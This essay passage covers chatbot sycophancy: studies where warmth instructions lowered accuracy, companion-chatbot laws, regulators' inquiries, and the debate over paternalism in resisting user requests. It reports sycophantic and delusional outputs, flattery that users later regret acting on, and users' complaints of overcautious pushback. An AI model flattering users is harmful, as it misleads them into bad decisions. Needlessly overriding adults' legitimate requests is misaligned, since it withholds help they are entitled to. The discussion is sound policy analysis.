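OpenAI said it changed ChatGPT's default personality in January 2026 by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, so experiments with instructions are the closest evidence on its presets. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, though less consistently than training did. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. It scored best when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. A preset can probably offer warmth safely if it specifies where to be warm, but neither team tested ChatGPT's own presets.

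### Legal limits

Legislators have concentrated on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both have rules on disclosing that the companion is a machine and require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires regular break reminders for users known to be minors and allows people harmed by a violation to sue. These rules address some of the dangers of dependence, but neither law limits how much a chatbot may flatter users.

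Regulators have done more to question AI companies than to set rules for them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement but does not itself limit how companies design chatbots. That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to warn leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs and to ask for independent audits. The letter is not binding, but the states can sue under existing consumer-protection laws.

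### The paternalism objection

Some users think a company should not overrule what adults ask for. One reader who replied to Simo's announcement described ChatGPT as something like a friend that had strengthened their relationships with people, and complained that OpenAI's safety routing often interfered. The reader also argued that if careful companies refuse to meet this need, less scrupulous ones will. Another user wrote that pushback from a model "can just become paternalism when I'm trying to get something done".

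These are individual accounts, and the #keep4o campaign surveyed people who already wanted GPT-4o back. The comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied are better evidence. If people often prefer agreement because they are right, a developer that treats their approval as a weakness will sometimes override good judgement.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In its published examples, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan breaks the rules if it responds by stressing the need for ethical justification. But in October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It placed this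 section at the root level, so users cannot override it, even if they are adults who understand the risks and want to depend on ChatGPT for company.

A more suspicious version of the objection is that resisting users serves the company's own interests. OpenAI says its goals match its users', because people who get real help will keep subscribing. But long emotional conversations cost money to run under a flat subscription, and they have led to lawsuits, so a company could present cost-cutting as concern for users. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to give in to users, as its growth target after the release of GPT-5 showed. Its public actions are consistent with both care for users and a long-term interest in its reputation, so they can't establish its motive.

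The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that people may not later endorse what they choose in the moment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests. The best direct evidence is that Claude users gave ratings well below average where they had acted on the model's words and regretted it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide less direct evidence, because the team did not ask participants a month later about the flattery they had rated highly.

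OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also provides some evidence of what people endorse when they consider the rules in advance. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of their disagreements. However, the company ran the survey itself, and people may support a general rule against flattery while still enjoying praise for their own cover letter.

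A stronger test would be to first ask people what kind of feedback they want, randomly assign them a candid or a flattering assistant for a few months, and then ask which they would choose. If most of the people given the flattering assistant still preferred it after learning how their decisions turned out, labs would find it much harder to answer the charge of paternalism.

Until someone runs such a test, OpenAI's rule that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness is a partial answer. An applicant who asks for encouragement and no criticism has made a deliberate choice, while a thumbs up on a flattering reply doesn't show that the user made one. The rule protects people less well when their judgement is impaired, because someone who is developing a delusion can also explicitly ask to be believed.
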